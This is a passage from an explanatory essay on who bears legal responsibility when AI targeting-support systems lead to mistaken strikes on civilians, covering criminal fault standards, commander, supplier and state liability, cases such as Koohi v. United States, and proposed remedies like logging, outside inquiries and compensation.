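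The legal scholar Tim McFarland proposes treating wilful blindness as knowledge, which would cover an officer who realised that a target was very probably civilian and avoided finding out. No ICC judgment has adopted this reading, and Coco notes that the prosecutor might still be unable to prove intent.

Other courts have accepted less than intent. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, includes recklessness, which means accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed this definition. The definition would cover an officer who foresaw that the machine might be wrong and approved the strike anyway, but not one who trusted the machine completely. National laws can go further and punish negligence, the failure to notice a risk a reasonable person would have noticed.

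The table applies these standards to an officer who approves a machine's recommendation and kills a family.

| What the officer knew or did | Intent required | Recklessness enough | Negligence enough | No fault required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that the target was a family | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knew that half of the system's flags were wrong, and looked no further | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
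| Never asked how often it was wrong, though a careful officer would have | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Checked everything feasible and was still wrong | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |

The United States has not joined the ICC. Its service members answer to military courts, which can also punish negligent dereliction of duty. American prosecutors can therefore bring charges under a lower standard, but no criminal charges are on record in any of the four American cases from 1988 to 2021.

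### What the officer knew about errors

Whether an officer was reckless or negligent depends heavily on what they knew about the system. In the earlier example, 95 percent of the system's flags were correct in the manufacturer's trial, but only 49 percent were correct in a town where few people were combatants. If an officer has heard only the first figure and relies on it, the mistake is an honest one, and most of the fault lies with whoever passed the figure on without explaining it. But an officer who knows the second figure and still approves strikes on the flags alone is taking an enormous risk with other people's lives.

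The duty of precautions includes checking the target, and Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The treaty sets no threshold for how much doubt triggers this rule. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, applies the duty separately to the stages of legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. With a system like Lavender, someone must decide which members of an armed group are lawful targets, whether a particular man is one of them, and whether he is in the house the aircraft is about to bomb.

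An accuracy figure for one stage doesn't cover the others. Suppose the legal definition is right, and classification and location are each correct 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. Both will be correct only 81 percent of the time, so nearly one strike in five will go wrong.

A targeting officer can reasonably rely on a system without understanding its code, just as a pilot can rely on an altimeter without recalculating the altitude. But the officer needs to know that someone has tested the system in similar conditions, what share of its recommendations are wrong there, and which checks it does not perform. The officer also needs the time and evidence to act on a doubt.

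Intent is harder to judge when an officer knows the error rate. Suppose an officer approves 100 recommended targets, knowing that one recommendation in ten is wrong. The officer can sincerely believe that each target is probably lawful, yet be almost certain that some of the 100 are not. The ICC's statute treats people as intending a consequence if they know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, which seems to describe the wrongful deaths here. But the crime of attacking civilians also requires that the officer meant civilians to be the object of an attack, which is not true of any of the 100 strikes.

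A conviction for recklessness is more plausible, because the officer foresaw the deaths and accepted them. But every commander knows that some strikes go wrong, so a prosecutor would also have to show that the risk was unjustified, for instance because ten more minutes of checking would have prevented most of the errors.

### The superior

Under command responsibility, the ICC can convict a commander of failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about the crimes. It is easier to prove that a commander should have known than to prove intent, so command responsibility looks like a promising way to prosecute a general who allowed three minutes for each target.

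However, the general is liable as a commander only if somebody under their command committed a crime. On the usual view, only a human being can commit one, so a fault in a machine does not count. An analyst who honestly believed the machine's output has not committed the crime either, so the general is not liable as a commander.

Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias propose a way round this, which Coco discusses. They would count any forbidden act as a crime for this purpose, even if no one was guilty of it. A commander who let a weapon keep attacking civilians could then be responsible for failing to stop it. Courts and states have not taken up this idea, which also assumes that command responsibility is a separate offence rather than a way of sharing in someone else's.

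Prosecutors could still charge a superior for the superior's own orders. Bo expects that cases involving AI will increasingly concern omissions, such as a failure to supervise, and whether the accused could foresee the risk. Those questions would fit a rushed review better than the question of whether the last person to approve the strike intended to kill civilians.

### Programmers and suppliers

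A programmer who deliberately wrote unlawful targets into a system could be guilty of a war crime, but one who made an ordinary error is much harder to convict. The programmer may have written the code years before the war, and many other people then tested the system, bought it and decided where to use it. Bo writes that courts would have to ask what harm the developer could foresee, and that this may be impossible to answer because some systems are opaque. Lawyers who review new weapons, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires, might also be liable if they failed to identify an unlawful one, but this is also untested.

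Bereaved families are more likely to sue a supplier for money. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 did so and lost in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. They accused the United States of operating the *Vincennes* negligently, and several companies that helped build Aegis, including General Electric and RCA, of designing it badly. They argued that all the defendants shared responsibility for the crew mistaking the airliner for an F-14.

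The government and the companies first argued that judges should not review such a decision. The court disagreed, citing a 1900 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy must return two fishing boats it had seized in the war with Spain. It reasoned that American judges could therefore examine military decisions even when the claimants were enemy civilians, and that awarding money would not require judges to direct military operations.

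The claim against the government failed because nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress has consented to many negligence claims, but not to those arising from "combatant activities" in "time of war". Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the judges decided that the exception still applied because the executive had deliberately entered a significant armed conflict to protect shipping in the Gulf.

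They gave three main reasons why Congress would have wanted to exclude such claims. Fear of lawsuits might make troops too cautious in battle. War harms so many innocent people that it would make little sense to compensate only the few harmed by negligence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for harm they caused while protecting their own lives.

On this reading, the exception applies regardless of how well anyone judged. It applies whether the missiles "turn out to be 'smart' or dumb", and would have applied even if the crew had deliberately shot down the airliner to further a military objective.

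The claims against the companies failed too. The court reasoned that forces in combat owe no duty of care to the people they attack, and that making suppliers liable would create such a duty indirectly. So no judge decided whether the Aegis displays were defective, although the Navy's investigator had recommended considering changes to them. Relatives of four other passengers sued the government and 12 contractors in U.S. District Court, in *Nejad v. United States*, and also lost.

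The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* may have weakened the suppliers' protection. In 2016 a Taliban operative employed through the contractor Fluor blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, suffered brain injuries and sued Fluor for supervising the man negligently. Lower courts rejected the suit because it arose from combat. In April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the connection to combat did not by itself bar the suit, because the military had not ordered or authorised Fluor's alleged conduct. The combat exception protects the government's own decisions and doesn't automatically extend to contractors.

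The judges also restated a 1988 test that protects a supplier of defective equipment if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers. There is generally no protection for a stock model or for a defect that the specifications did not address. If the Pentagon ordered a program that merges intelligence and never specified whether it should warn users about old data, a supplier sued for leaving out the warning would struggle to pass this test.

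Families in Minab could still lose. A court could treat a missile strike as the military's own decision, as in *Koohi*, and foreign claimants would have to show that an American state's law applies to deaths abroad. Their case also differs from that of Hencely, an American soldier injured by an enemy's bomb.

The 1988 test also gives suppliers a legal reason to put warnings in writing. A commander who received a written warning about outdated records will find it hard to claim an honest mistake.

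Some suppliers also set limits on use. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and said the models were not reliable enough for such weapons. It was willing to support intelligence analysis and operational planning. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Resolving this dispute over permitted uses would not have settled who answers when a permitted use kills the wrong people.

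### The state

A mistaken strike is easiest to connect to the state, because nobody has to show which member of its armed forces was at fault. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that AI raises no unique problem here, since a commander still authorises the weapon on the state's behalf. If a future weapon could change its own rules of operation, Pacholska would treat it much like an organ of the state. A purely mechanical failure usually excuses the state because it counts as an event beyond the state's control, but an overlooked design fault may not.

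Lawyers disagree about whether a mistaken attack breaks the rule of distinction. On one reading, a force that bombs a school believing it is a barracks has directed its attack at a barracks and so has not broken the rule. On another, attacking a school breaks the rule whatever the force believed. A middle position excuses only reasonable mistakes. Pacholska traces the difficulty to gaps in the law that predate AI.

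Even if this argument succeeds, the state may still have broken its duty to take precautions, which depends on what its forces could feasibly have checked. A breach of that duty looks like the stronger claim over Minab, because simple checks would have revealed the school.

Even a strong claim needs a court with jurisdiction to hear it. In 1989 Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, and the two governments settled in 1996 before the court ruled. The United States agreed to pay $300,000 for each Iranian victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not, without admitting legal liability. The families were paid because their government pursued the case, and a government on better terms with Washington might not have done so.

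### Rules that require human judgement

Governments have mostly responded to AI by promising to keep people involved. These promises can prevent errors, but they leave it largely unclear who answers for those that still happen.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). It also requires people who authorise or operate the weapons it covers to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. Because the directive covers weapons, a program that only recommends targets falls largely outside it. Tan argued in July 2026 for updating the directive's definitions without completely rewriting them.

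In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's standard into law and make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its operational testing office would check that systems work against opponents who adapt, although the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

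The draft requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". That is closer to naming who answers for errors, but it governs how the Pentagon designs and uses its systems. The provisions the Arms Control Association describes include no new penalty for officers and no compensation for victims.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, also covers decision-support systems. Endorsing states undertake to train the people who use or approve these systems, so that they understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration calls for a responsible human chain of command, but it is not legally binding.

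In 2019, government experts at UN-backed talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons agreed on 11 guiding principles, but not on a definition of the weapons. One principle is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. In 2022 the experts added that a state is responsible for every wrongful act it commits with an autonomous weapon. This restates existing law and does not resolve the dispute about mistakes.

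Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted a review conference in November 2026 to open negotiations on binding rules. The conference instead agreed to spend two more years trying to "elaborate" a possible accord, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia blocked formal negotiations.

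A separate UN process covers military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in June, warns that armed forces are adopting military AI faster than they can test it. The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, goes further in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, asking states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until they have agreed on rules for human judgement and accountability.

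Presidents Trump and Xi may have agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had, Voice of America reported that month, but no written statement released after the talks included this. An officer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is male is "involved", so a written agreement would need to say what the human must do.

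### More lawful targets

The law can also fail to protect civilians when every target is correct and nobody breaks a rule. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, point out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies have usually attacked far fewer targets than they legally could, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they could not find more.

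Software that finds lawful targets much faster removes much of that last limit. An army that wants to hit as many targets as possible can then cause far more destruction without breaking the law. This argument holds even if the software improves accuracy, because the targets are assumed to be lawful. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical, and that nobody knows whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

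As one remedy, the two scholars propose a stricter rule of proportionality for strikes that use decision support. The law could presume that a strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky accepts that lawyers would struggle to define a high-value target, and that the defending side might hide its fighters among civilians to gain protection from the rule.

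A fixed limit on civilian deaths per strike would not cap total deaths. Suppose an army without the software carries out 100 strikes a year and each kills 20 civilians, for a total of 2,000. With the software, it carries out 1,825 strikes a year, as in the earlier example. Even if the law limits each strike to five civilian deaths, the strikes could kill more than 9,000 civilians a year. Restricting strikes to high-value targets limits the number of attacks more directly.

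Applying the stricter rule only when software has helped also gives commanders a reason to plan strikes without a program that might notice a clinic, or to use the program and keep no record of it. A limit that applied to every strike would be harder to evade.

### Other remedies

Coco suggests that lawmakers consider punishing negligent mistakes made with automated weapons, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes, or even punishing mistakes without requiring proof of fault. Another suggestion is to make operators explain in full why they accepted a machine's target. Early experiments found less automation bias among people who had to account for their decisions, though other researchers dispute this.

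A negligence offence would cover the officer who never asked about errors. An analyst who did everything a reasonable person could in three minutes should not be convicted of it. It would cover the person who set the deadline only if lawmakers wrote it to include those who organise the review. If the offence required no fault, the analyst would be convicted anyway. An offence of that kind should be rejected for individuals, because it would write the moral crumple zone into law by punishing people for errors they had little power to prevent.

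Logging is useful whichever defendant is at fault. A record of what the screen showed, and for how long, can prove that an officer ignored a warning or that no warning appeared. It can also show whether a supplier's product worked as promised. But the armed force owns the log, and the Senate's draft would not help a family unless somebody outside the force could read that log.

An outside investigation would give someone that access. States already have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes, but a strike that looks like an honest mistake may not raise suspicion. A better rule would require an inquiry after any credible report that a strike killed civilians by mistake. Investigators should come from outside the command that carried out the strike, and they should have a deadline for publishing what they can, so that officials cannot withhold the findings until after an election. Witnesses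 may speak more freely if prosecutors cannot use their statements against them, although this would make some prosecutions harder.

Rebecca Crootof proposes in *War Torts* (2022) that states should pay for civilian harm they cause in war, whether or not the act was lawful. A family would not have to prove what an officer believed or how a program worked. Two of the objections in *Koohi* are much weaker against this proposal, because the state pays and no sailor is punished. The objection about singling out a few victims is also weaker, because Crootof would compensate people harmed by lawful attacks too.

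Payment may not make states much more careful. At the higher rate from the 1996 settlement, compensation for the 156 deaths on the Minab prosecutor's list would cost about $47 million, less than the price of 25 Tomahawk missiles at roughly $2 million each. Compensation also leaves families without an explanation unless an inquiry comes with it. States would have to agree to the scheme, and they could start with mistaken strikes, where the attacking force accepts that it hit people it had no reason to kill.
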